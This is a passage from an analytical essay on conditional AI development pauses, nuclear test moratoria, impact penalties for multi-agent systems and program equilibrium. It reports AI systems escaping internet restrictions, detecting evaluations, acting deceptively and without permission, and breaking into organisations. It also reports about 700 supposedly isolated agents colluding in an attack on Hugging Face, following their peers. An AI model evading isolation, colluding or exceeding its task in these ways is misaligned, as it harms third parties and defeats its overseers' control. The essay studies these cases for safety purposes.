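Mowshowitz also objected to Alexander on moral grounds. Alexander had compared working for an AI company with paying to use its models. Mowshowitz answered that this was just the argument that someone else will do the evil thing if I don't, and wrote, "I fully reject it." He thinks people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

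Mowshowitz's position on the consequences is less absolute. He agreed that the prospects under Plan C would suffer if every careful company and employee stopped, but doubted that a few more resignations would have the same effect. He also accepted that a cost-benefit analysis could sometimes justify doing something wrong, as long as people did not pretend it was innocent. His position could therefore allow a developer to resume after a failed pause, though he would still hold it responsible for what it built, as Williams would have.

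### Pausing a country first

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to take the same approach with China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China still seemed determined to build superintelligence, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead, and would look for other ways to slow China down.

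If others don't follow a pause, the damage depends on how much of its lead America loses. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind, and estimates they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They learn from the outputs of American models and save computing power by using methods that American companies have already tested. If American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy, so a month's delay should shrink the American lead by less than a month.

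ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would use up a good part of the lead, but probably not all of it. Holding back releases might even preserve the lead. These scenarios involve a slowdown, and a complete halt would use up more of it. Lifland thinks researchers need many years to make superintelligence safe, far longer than any American lead. On that view, a unilateral pause is useful mainly for the agreement it might bring about.

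### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The nuclear powers tried pausing first on several occasions. On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was suspending nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It said it would be free to resume if they did not. Both kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed on 30 September.

The Soviet Union had given up very little, since it announced its pause just after finishing a large series of tests and just before the Americans were due to begin one. American officials therefore dismissed the pause as propaganda. The pause and public fear of fallout both added to international pressure on them, but President Eisenhower waited until scientists from both sides had met in Geneva to discuss how to detect tests. On 22 August, a day after the conference ended, he offered to suspend American testing for a year from 31 October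 if the Soviet Union also refrained. By then the Soviet pause had lasted almost five months without the Americans halting their own tests.

All three countries hurried to finish their tests before the deadline, but the Soviet Union missed it, exploding two more bombs on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but that he would continue the suspension for the time being. No more Soviet tests followed, and the moratorium lasted almost three years. If Eisenhower had applied his condition strictly, it would have ended in its first week. A company that pauses and then sees a rival finish one last training run would face a similar choice.

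The three governments never turned the moratorium into a binding agreement, and their promises became looser. In August 1959 the Soviet Union said it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. At the end of that year, Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again and promised only to give notice before doing so.

France was not part of the moratorium. It exploded its first atomic bomb in Algeria on 13 February 1960, and three more by the end of April 1961. Soviet negotiators complained that a member of the Western alliance was developing weapons while the Soviet Union held back. The Soviet promise did not make clear whether a French test counted as the Western powers resuming. Neither the United States nor Britain had resumed testing, but the Soviet government could argue that its opponents as a group were gaining ground.

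On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, citing both the French tests and Western threats over Berlin. The first explosion came two days later. The French tests were probably more of an excuse than the main cause. The Soviet Union had tolerated them for a year and a half, and it was now in a confrontation with the West over Berlin, where the Wall had gone up that month. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev had told scientists of the decision in July. Sakharov objected and was overruled.

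The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks, but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. In a televised address that March, President Kennedy said he would never again offer "an uninspected moratorium", and complained that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret during negotiations. He also said that a free society could not stay ready to resume testing, because it could not keep its best scientists working on experiments that might never take place.

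AI companies may find it easier to stay ready to resume. Under Irving's plan, researchers would keep working with existing models and could return to training new ones. But the more thoroughly a company stops, the longer it will take to restart, and a rival that has prepared in secret can use that time.

### Kennedy's promise

Kennedy nevertheless made a new offer on 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington. He said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The promise took effect at once, but an atmospheric test by another country would release him from it. He added that the promise was no substitute for a treaty, but that he hoped it would help bring one about.

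On 2 July, Khrushchev proposed a partial test ban. Negotiators in Moscow agreed on the text on 25 July, about six weeks after Kennedy's speech. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that the speech had begun a series of conciliatory steps by both sides. For example, the Soviet Union published the speech in full and stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts.

It is hard to say how much the promise contributed. Kennedy announced in the same speech that the three governments had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow, and the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both superpowers the previous October. The United States also gave up little by making the promise, since neither country had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962 and the Americans could go on testing underground.

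But Kennedy's promise avoided the worst problem of the earlier moratorium. Because it covered only atmospheric tests, he could tell without inspectors whether its condition still held. Negotiators were also about to meet, so the Soviet Union could respond by agreeing to a treaty instead of an informal pause. France and China did not sign the treaty. China's first atmospheric test, in October 1964, would have released the United States from Kennedy's promise, but by then the treaty bound the United States.

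### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the late summer of 2026, for reasons that had little to do with its rivals. In August it found that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The company paused its biggest training run to tighten security and do more safety tests, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

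Rodriguez considers this an expensive and admirable decision, but notes that OpenAI then released Astra even though the testers had told the company that they could not establish whether it was safe. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested.

Anthropic also paused some of its work that month. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic had just disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, which was reason enough to stop without prompting from OpenAI. The dates alone therefore don't show that one company followed the other. Neither company had offered to hold back for as long as the other did.

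OpenAI paused for a second time after an agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions on 20 September and consulted a public chatbot. The company stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It then scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model. In a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would go ahead with tasks without permission. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

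OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, before OpenAI announced its second pause, so the launch was not a response to that pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though it limited access at first. OpenAI had not offered a mutual pause, so these releases don't show that either company would have refused one.

Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic treat the cancelled release as if it were such an offer. Anthropic had a clear lead with Opus 5.5, so he thought it could hold back new models at that level or above until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released its next major upgrade or someone else caught up. For legal reasons, he advised Anthropic to do this without announcing it. A silent pause might avoid antitrust trouble, but OpenAI would have had to guess from the absence of new models that Anthropic was reciprocating.

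If the truce ever began, it ended before the end of the year. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. By 19 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google had two new models, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay to its next model, which Amodei announced on 30 November, looks more like what Irving had in mind. The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in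 AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.

The delay may set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research continued. Lifland estimates that it would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Rivals judging how much Anthropic had sacrificed would reach very different answers depending on which figure they used.

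They might also doubt that the company had given up anything. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or could check when training began. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably changed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Anthropic filed the prospectus on 26 October, so it had decided on the delay before Irving published his proposal.

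A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement. According to UA.News, it proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. The limits were a proposal for the future, and the statement did not commit OpenAI to a delay like Anthropic's. But Anthropic had not made its delay, or any extension of it, depend on what OpenAI did. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if security was not good enough by January.

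## AI agents that disregard harm another agent would cause

A company's managers decide whether to accept the argument that someone else will do it anyway, but an AI agent can act on that argument because its designers accidentally wrote it into the agent's objective. This can happen through an impact penalty, a safety measure that reduces the agent's reward when the agent changes the world relative to a baseline.

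Designers use impact penalties because they cannot list everything an agent should leave alone. An agent that earns its reward only by carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′).

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the agent acts, and *s*′ is the baseline state. *d* measures how far *s* departs from *s*′, and *β* sets the weight given to that difference. With a suitable *β*, the agent walks round the vase because the detour loses little reward, but it still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

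### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind showed a problem with this baseline using a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, nothing can restore the starting state. An agent penalized for irreversible changes therefore has a reason to take the dish off the belt, a behaviour researchers call interference.

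The inaction baseline, which is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing, removes that reason. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gets no penalty when that happens. But this baseline can give an agent a reason to undo its own good work. Suppose its task is to take a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so once the agent has collected its reward, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

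A stepwise version avoids this by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) illustrated a gap in this version in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, using an agent that opens a door to go out. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for this when it opens the door, but closing the door again doesn't reduce the penalty, because by then the baseline already includes the vase breaking. They recommended going back to a baseline that runs from the start of the task.

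Each of these inaction baselines changes only what the agent does and leaves the wind, the customer and any other AI agent to carry on as they would have. They are all part of the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, so another agent's decision is treated the same way as the wind. The 2020 paper defends leaving such events out of the penalty on the grounds that, although doing nothing may lead to a bad outcome, "the agent does not cause these outcomes". That is reasonable in the sushi example. But when the other party is an agent making the same calculation, replaceability reasoning uses the same step to get from "someone else will do it" to "my holding back changes nothing".

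### Two agents and a valve

Suppose agents A and B can each earn 2 by opening a valve. If either opens it, the flood does 10 units of harm, and if both open it the harm is still 10. With an inaction baseline, A's score for opening the valve is

2 − *β* × (harm if A opens it − harm if A does nothing),

where B does whatever A expects it to do in both cases. Let *β* be 1. If A expects B to leave the valve alone, opening it scores 2 − (10 − 0), or −8. If A expects B to open it, opening it scores 2 − (10 − 10), or 2. Doing nothing always scores 0.

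So A and B each open the valve if they expect the other to. If both expect this, both open it, and both forecasts are correct. Each agent measures its own impact as 0, so neither is penalized for any of the damage, even though the harm is 10 compared with a world in which neither had acted.

Each agent scores 2 if both open the valve and 0 if neither does. In the stag hunt between two developers, both preferred mutual restraint and only had to trust each other. Here, better communication could make things worse, because two agents that want high scores would do best to assure each other that they will open the valve.

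A heavier penalty helps only when A is unsure about B. With *β* at 1, A opens the valve if it thinks B is more than 80 per cent likely to open it. With *β* at 10, the threshold is 98 per cent. If A is certain that B will open the valve, no value of *β* changes A's choice, because the penalty multiplies an impact of 0.

A's penalty is also small if A acts first. Suppose A opens the valve now and B would have opened it two steps later, so A only brings the flood forward. If each future step counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, as it might in the stepwise penalty of 2018, those two steps carry about 2 per cent of the total weight. A's penalty would then be about 0.2 instead of 10.

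An impact of 0 is correct if B has already opened the valve and nobody can shut it. A is then like Parfit's Y, who acts when the victim is about to die anyway. The error arises when each agent treats the other's choice as settled while both are still choosing.

### If each agent ignores the others

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) considered a similar formula for very powerful AIs, *U* = *u* − *μR*. The AI pursues a goal *u*, and *R* penalises it for making the world differ from one in which nobody switched it on. To give that other world a real probability, they imagined sending the starting signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. One way to measure *R* is to compare the two worlds on billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange.

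They recognised that several low-impact AIs might together have a large impact, so they proposed making each AI indifferent to the existence or output of the others. This works in the valve example. A calculates as if B were switched off, finds an impact of 10 and leaves the valve alone. B does the same, calculating as if A were switched off.

But Armstrong and Levinstein also showed that the same indifference can produce a large impact. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the planet is a large impact. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, could aim it together if each acted as if the other were off. Alice supplies the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Alice's answer counts as low-impact because the laser would miss without Bob's, and Bob's counts as low-impact for the same reason.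 With both coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid and deflects it.

That result is welcome, but two agents could flood a town in the same way if the floodgate had two locks and each agent opened one. The table shows the impact A would calculate for its own action, with the harm again set at 10.

| | A assumes B is switched off | A expects B to act |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent is enough to cause the harm** | 10 | 0 |
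| **The harm requires both agents** | 0 | 10 |

Neither assumption is safe in both cases. Armstrong and Levinstein called indifference a patch for one problem and did not claim that it ruled out others. They also warned that indifference could fail if the AIs were robots that could see each other. A robot that had to assume its neighbour was off while watching it move would need some strange explanation for what it saw, and its behaviour would be unpredictable.

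### Recent work with several agents

Some newer methods still change one agent's action at a time. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline because that baseline penalises each action only once and never penalises doing nothing. *MAGIC* (2026), a method for training teams of agents, measures an agent's influence by replacing its action while holding the others' actions fixed, then predicting how its teammates' futures would differ. MAGIC rewards useful influence rather than penalising harm, but the same comparison would give each agent at the valve an impact of 0.

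*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that did each other favours that could damage an absent team's work. The penalty reduced the rate of harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, so part of the improvement came from agents helping less.

The same experiments also tested automatic feedback instead of a penalty. When something broke, one version listed every file that agents had edited in the last round, and another traced the fault to the code responsible. The results suggest that feedback can help agents keep granting favours while carrying them out more safely. However, tracing can miss faults if it works by undoing one edit at a time. If two edits would each break the program on its own, undoing either one leaves it broken, so the test would clear both.

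### Three repairs

The most direct fix is to count the agents' joint effect by comparing the outcome with one in which neither agent acted. Each agent that opens the valve is then penalized for all 10 units of harm and scores −8, whatever the other does.

The agents could also split the penalty, following Glover's principle of divisibility. With two agents, each would lose 5 and score −3, so neither would open the valve. But with six agents, each would lose about 1.7 if they all opened it, less than the 2 it gained. Their combined gain of 12 would exceed the harm of 10, which might justify the flood if the gains were worth something to people. But an agent's reward is often only a training signal, in which case nobody receives the 12, so it is safer to penalize each agent for the full harm.

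*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) scales each agent's penalty by a score for its responsibility, and calculates the smallest penalty that would keep harm from the whole system below a chosen limit. How well this would work in the valve case depends on how the score is calculated. If it were calculated by changing one agent's action at a time, both agents would score 0 and no penalty would be large enough.

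Counting the joint effect also requires deciding which agents to penalize. If A were penalized for the flood even when it left the valve alone, it would have a reason to stop B by force, which is the kind of interference the inaction baseline is meant to prevent. The penalty should therefore apply only to agents that take part. Someone must also decide which agents to remove from the baseline, and A cannot remove an agent it doesn't know about.

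A conditional rule would have A refrain only if B refrains. The impact penalty already has nearly the same effect, since A leaves the valve alone when it expects B to do so. The rule improves on the penalty only if it requires A to rely on evidence of B's action instead of a forecast. If each agent must see the other open the valve before opening it, neither goes first and the valve stays shut. OpenAI's release clause has the same advantage, because it applies only after a rival has acted.

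That protection lasts only while every agent follows the rule. If 20 agents each independently have a 95 per cent chance of following it, there is only a 36 per cent chance that all of them will. In the valve example, an agent that breaks the rule frees the others to act, but they do no further damage because the first opening has already caused the flood. If each agent that acted added one unit of harm instead, a single faulty agent would lead to 20 units rather than one when the other 19 saw it and followed.

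Doubt can have the same effect before anyone has broken the rule. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) describes a game, invented by Bob Wolf, in which 20 people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player can expect more money from holding back only if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the other 19 will all hold back. If they decide independently, each must be at least 89 per cent likely to do so.

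Hofstadter thought it obvious that nobody should push the button, but Wolf said he would. A player may suspect that another player will waver, then realise that everyone must have the same suspicion, and soon pushing seems the only sensible choice. Hofstadter called this reverberant doubt, and thought that cleverer players would succumb to it faster.

The remaining repair is for A to refrain regardless of what B does. One faulty agent then doesn't release the others from their commitment to refrain, and in the example with 20 agents the harm stays at one unit. However, A gives up 2 whenever B opens the valve anyway, and may give up more if B would do more harm than A. If B would do 15 units of harm by opening the valve more clumsily, and A could have kept it to 10 by going first, A's refusal makes the outcome worse by 5.

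An agent that refuses to cause harm regardless of what other agents would do has to know which acts to refuse. Designers turned to impact penalties because they could not list all of those acts. Unconditional refusal therefore suits harms that people can describe in advance, such as breaking into someone else's computers. Counting the agents' joint effect is better for side effects that nobody foresaw, as long as someone can keep track of the agents involved.

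### Why companies are different

The same conditional rule can make a company more careful and an agent less careful, because the two would have acted differently without it.

| | Without the rule | With the rule "hold back only if the others do" |
|---|---|---|
| **A developer already racing** | Goes ahead | Holds back if its rivals do |
| **An agent that would refuse** | Refuses | May act if the others act |
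| **An agent with an inaction baseline** | Acts if it expects the others to | Acts only after seeing the others act |

A conditional pledge adds restraint for the developer only when its rivals hold back, but it takes away none that the developer already had. If designers gave the same pledge to an AI agent that would otherwise have refused, they would be giving it an excuse to go ahead when others do.

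Other agents' actions can affect an agent's choice even without a rule. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

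That agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to carry on. This is closer to following a crowd than to replaceability reasoning, because the agent did not claim that the harm would happen without it. METR also had an AI system sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system tagged 97 as wanting access to, or information about, the program that scored their work, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. No category covered the belief that the attack would go ahead anyway. METR did not have time to check the sorting carefully.

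At least one agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. If it had followed a rule of refraining only while others did, it would have been free to join. Agents could also persuade each other to hold back. When one asked the others whether it should email an outside researcher to request access to data, another objected on ethical grounds, and the first dropped the idea.

### When the other agent is a copy

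Developers often run many copies of one model at once. If A and B are copies in the same situation, "another agent will do it" is partly a prediction about A's own policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions. The inaction baseline is the case in which A does nothing and B opens the valve. If the copies always choose alike, that case can't occur. Either both open the valve and the harm is 10, or neither does and there is no harm.

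In 1983, Hofstadter had made a similar argument about people. He invited 20 friends to play a prisoner's dilemma in which each sent in one choice, cooperate or defect, to be used against all 19 others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the other player got nothing. Everyone would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

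Hofstadter reasoned that if logic determines the answer, it must determine the same answer for every rational player. Each player should therefore compare only the outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice, and so should cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason this way and count on each other to do the same.

Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, some of the six for reasons Hofstadter thought were wrong, such as not wanting to appear in print as a defector. Sidney Nagel, who defected with regret, explained that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Hofstadter agreed that one player's choice could not cause another's. He compared the players to people who have each divided 507 by 13 and sealed the answer in an envelope. Someone who corrects their answer from 49 to 39 does not change what is in the other envelopes, but now has good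 reason to expect that they contain 39 too.

His friends had different temperaments and ideas about rationality, so Nagel had a point. The argument fits copies of a model better. A should estimate the chance that B will open the valve if A does not. If A weighs its gain of 2 against the actual harm of 10, it should refrain when that chance is below 80 per cent. Suppose A knows that copies of its model open the valve 95 per cent of the time. A would then open it if B's choice were independent of its own. But if B always matched A, B would not open the valve if A refrained.

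Real copies fall in between, because they receive different instructions and messages, and their outputs are partly random. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were instances of the same model or similar models. Of the 533 already active on the message board, more than 90 per cent quickly joined the attack, but at least one refused. If a copy refuses because of something specific to its instructions, its refusal is little evidence of what the others would do. The high rate of joining also doesn't prove that the agents would have made the same choice separately, since they were persuading and directing each other.

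Similarity between copies can also make restraint less likely. If a copy notices that it is inclined to open the valve, it has evidence that the others are too, and this is how reverberant doubt begins.

Superrationality applies more clearly to the developer than to any single copy, because the developer sets the policy for all of them. If the developer trains the model to refuse regardless of what other agents would do, no copy can say that another copy would do it anyway, except when the training fails. The copies don't have to promise each other anything or read each other's code to find out how alike they are. Agents from other developers may still cause the harm.

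The developer could also build this into the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein compared the actual world with the world as it would probably be if nobody had switched the AI on. If a single switch starts every copy, no copy would be running in that other world, so A's impact at the valve is 10. If each copy has its own switch, the others would still be running, and A's impact could be 0 again.

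## AI agents that make conditional commitments to each other

Other people can inspect a program's code, and its owner can fix how it will respond to each situation before it runs. A company's managers, by contrast, can always change their minds, and nobody can read their intentions in advance. Two developers who don't trust each other's managers might therefore trust each other's programs, if they let the programs decide. The same approach could help AI agents that trade or negotiate for different owners.

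Each owner then chooses a program instead of an action, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. The pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither owner could do better by changing only their own program.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He applied it to a prisoner's dilemma in which two programmers each decide whether to let the public use their disk space. Each of them submits this program:

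*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Suppose both developers in the earlier example, where building alone gains 12, submit this program. The texts match, so both refrain and get 0. If A submits anything else, even a cleverer program, the texts differ, so B's program builds and A gets at most −8. The same is true for B, so neither developer has a reason to switch.

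B can no longer break its promise after A has refrained, because B's program makes the final choice. Neither developer has to move first, since each program reads the other's text before either acts. "I will if you will" is also no longer ambiguous, because each program's choice depends on the other's text rather than on the other's choice.

The arrangement is fragile, though. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program, a note for human readers that doesn't affect what the program does, would make the other program defect. The developers would have to agree on every character beforehand. They could instead give each program a list of acceptable partners, but somebody would have to examine every candidate in advance.

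### Cooperating when there is a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) looked for programs that respond to what the other program will do, however it is written. If each program starts by running the other to find out, neither ever reaches a decision.

Barasz and colleagues used proofs instead. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

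Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's and mutual defection would also fit their rule. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that *if* a certain statement has a proof, the statement is true. Then, by Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement itself, which is surprising because the conditional claim looks much weaker than the statement.

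Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose this statement has a proof. Then there is a proof that A's program cooperates, and a proof that B's does.
2. Each program searches for exactly such a proof about the other, so each would find one and cooperate.
3. So if the statement has a proof, it is true. The formal system can establish this from the code of the two programs, without assuming that the proof exists.
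4. By Löb's theorem, the statement does have a proof.
5. Each program finds the proof, and both cooperate.

The result is cooperation because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but none to defect. Two programs that cooperate *unless* they can prove that the other will defect end up defecting against each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting. The proof uses the same five steps, with "both programs defect" as the statement. In the two-developer example, the wording of the condition would determine whether the outcome is 0 or −8.

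Two FairBots don't need identical code. Their owners can write them in different programming languages, and even use somewhat different axioms.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, which Barasz and colleagues considered a waste. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits unconditional cooperators. The researchers defended this by comparing unconditional cooperators to a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it doesn't, and nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. PrudentBot's behavior is a problem for a developer that has promised to hold back whatever its rivals do, since a rival using PrudentBot would go ahead and build.

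Barasz and colleagues described their set-up as artificial, mainly because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and perhaps impossibly long computations. They also showed that no program can do best against every opponent, because somebody could always write an opponent that punishes that particular program. They did not conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

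### Programs that have to stop

The original FairBot may search for a proof forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. A FairBot with such a limit stops and defects if it finds no proof. Two of these FairBots still find the proof and cooperate if the limit is high enough.

A search that eventually stops may still take far too long. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10³⁴ possible strings of just 20 symbols, and an interesting proof is much longer than that. Practical software would need a cleverer way to search.

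Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, went back to running the other program but ended the regress by adding chance. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs play each other, each run starts another until one cooperates without running the other program. The run before it copies that choice, and so on back to the start, so both programs always cooperate.

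If the probability is 5 per cent, the chain lasts 20 runs on average. Against a rival that always builds, B's program would refrain 5 per cent of the time and get −10 instead of −8, an average loss of 0.1. The rival would average −7.5, but it could get 0 by submitting the same program as B, so it has no reason to exploit this small weakness.

The method is harder to use in a larger group. If three programs each had to run both of the others, every run that didn't stop at once would start two more. If each program had a 5 per cent chance of cooperating without running the others, the process would go on forever about 95 per cent of the time. To be sure that it ended, that chance would have to be at least 50 per cent, which would make the programs easy to exploit.

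Ordinary programmers have found it difficult to write programs that make conditional commitments to each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

### What commitments can support

Tennenholtz also showed that program equilibrium applies well beyond the prisoner's dilemma. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved a more general result for commitment devices of any kind, such as a program, a contract or an agent with fixed instructions. For any two-player game with a finite number of choices, one set of devices can support every outcome in which each player gets, on average, at least what it could guarantee itself. Players are free not to commit, and the outcomes can involve a lottery.

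One of their examples is a divorcing couple who can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everybody else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, they escape the prisoner's dilemma.

The lawyers respond to each other's type, not to each other's final decision. Kalai and colleagues required every device to work this way to avoid contradictions. For example, if two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Each advertisement must instead give a definite price for every advertisement the other shop might place.

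The theorem covers bad and unfair outcomes too. In the two-developer example, each developer can guarantee itself −8 by building, so commitments could support any of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | A's average result | B's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 0 | 0 |
| A lottery gives A a 20 per cent chance to build alone; otherwise both refrain | 0.4 | −2 |
| A lottery gives A a 70 per cent chance to build alone; otherwise both refrain | 1.4 | −7 |
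| Both build | −8 | −8 |

Conditional commitments can also harm people outside the game. Kalai and colleagues mention shops that promise to match any competitor's price. These promises can hurt customers, even though they sound good, because a shop gains nothing by cutting its price if its competitors immediately do the same. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research which found that such promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller.

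The theorem establishes what commitments make possible, but the players still have to settle on one arrangement. Kalai and colleagues compared this to an estate agent's office with a huge number of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They thought ordinary conversation would usually be enough to choose one. If so, cheap talk, which could not make developers' promises credible, would help the players decide which binding promises to make.

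*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proves a similar folk theorem for players who have secrets and can also make disclosing them conditional. For example, a developer that didn't want to reveal how advanced its models were could let its agent disclose this only to an agent committed to disclosing the same.

### Language models that read each other's promises

Language models can read almost any code, though less reliably than programs that search for proofs, which can deal only with code that suits their methods. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers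 had removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent after they had scrambled all the names in the code.

Those scores are impressive but too low for high-stakes promises. If two agents each had an independent 88 per cent chance of reading the other correctly, both would be right 77 per cent of the time. In a group of three, where each agent reads two others, all six readings would be right only 46 per cent of the time. Conditional promises may also be harder to read than the test programs, because the reader has to work out how the other program will respond to the reader's own code. The models did worse on programs that make random choices, as Oesterheld's program does.

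Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play a ten-round game against each other. Each agent repeatedly saw its opponent's program and rewrote its own, for ten versions in all. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. They repeated each pairing ten times.

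Only the deceptive agents used feints often, but they did not score much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost a little to the other two types. In a simulated population where successful types became more common, both cooperation and deception could last in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their score took over.

The experiment is weaker evidence for program equilibrium than it first appears, because the programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first version and then relied increasingly on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents found that simple variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, worked nearly as well as anything else. Two developers who each decide only once whether to build a dangerous system would have no earlier moves to respond to.

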